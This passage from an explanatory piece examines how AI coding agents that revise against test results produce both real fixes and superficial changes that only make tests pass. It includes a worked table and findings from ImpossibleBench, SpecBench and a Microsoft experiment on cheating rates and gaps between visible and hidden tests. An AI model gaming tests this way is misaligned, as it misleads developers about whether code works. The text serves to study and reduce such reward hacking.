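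Revising is different because the agent uses the test results to decide what to change. Suppose a test fails because an invoice for an Irish customer lacks tax. The agent may correct the tax calculation, or it may add tax only for Ireland. Either change makes the test pass. Now suppose an agent writes 1,000 first drafts at the rates above (c = 0.2, s = 1, f = 0.05), and each round of revision makes 10% of the failing programs correct and another 15% pass while still being wrong.

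| Rounds of revision | Correct and passing | Wrong but passing | Still failing | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 40 | 760 | 83% |
| 1 | 276 | 154 | 570 | 64% |
| 5 | 432 | 388 | 180 | 53% |

Revision more than doubles the number of correct programs but makes a pass a less reliable sign that a program is correct. Among the first drafts, correct passes outnumber wrong ones by five to one, so reliability would rise if revision produced more than five real repairs for each superficial one.

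The evidence suggests revision often produces both real fixes and changes that only make the tests pass. In ImpossibleBench, letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average pass rate on normal SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the version with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the hidden tests that combined them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but fewer of the hidden ones, and more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened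 it. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

The researchers call this gap reward hacking, using the term to cover more than exploiting a flaw in the grader. Combining features is harder than building them separately, so an agent that had never seen the visible tests might show a gap too. The gap widens during revision, which is better evidence that working towards the visible tests causes part of it.

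Hiding all the tests from the agent lowers its performance. In the Microsoft experiment, Claude used its library for every feature and scored 222 in four of its six runs with access to the tests, but its best score without access was 189. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the normal tasks also fell. As a compromise, a developer can let the agent revise against some tests and judge the finished program by others. If she gives the agent the results of those other tests for another revision, she needs new tests to judge the next version.

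More tests of the same kind would not have helped in the Microsoft experiment, because they would have run on the same demonstration programs. Someone had to test the library through a program the agent had not written, as the researchers did for the runs without access, or disable parts of the library and see which tests failed.
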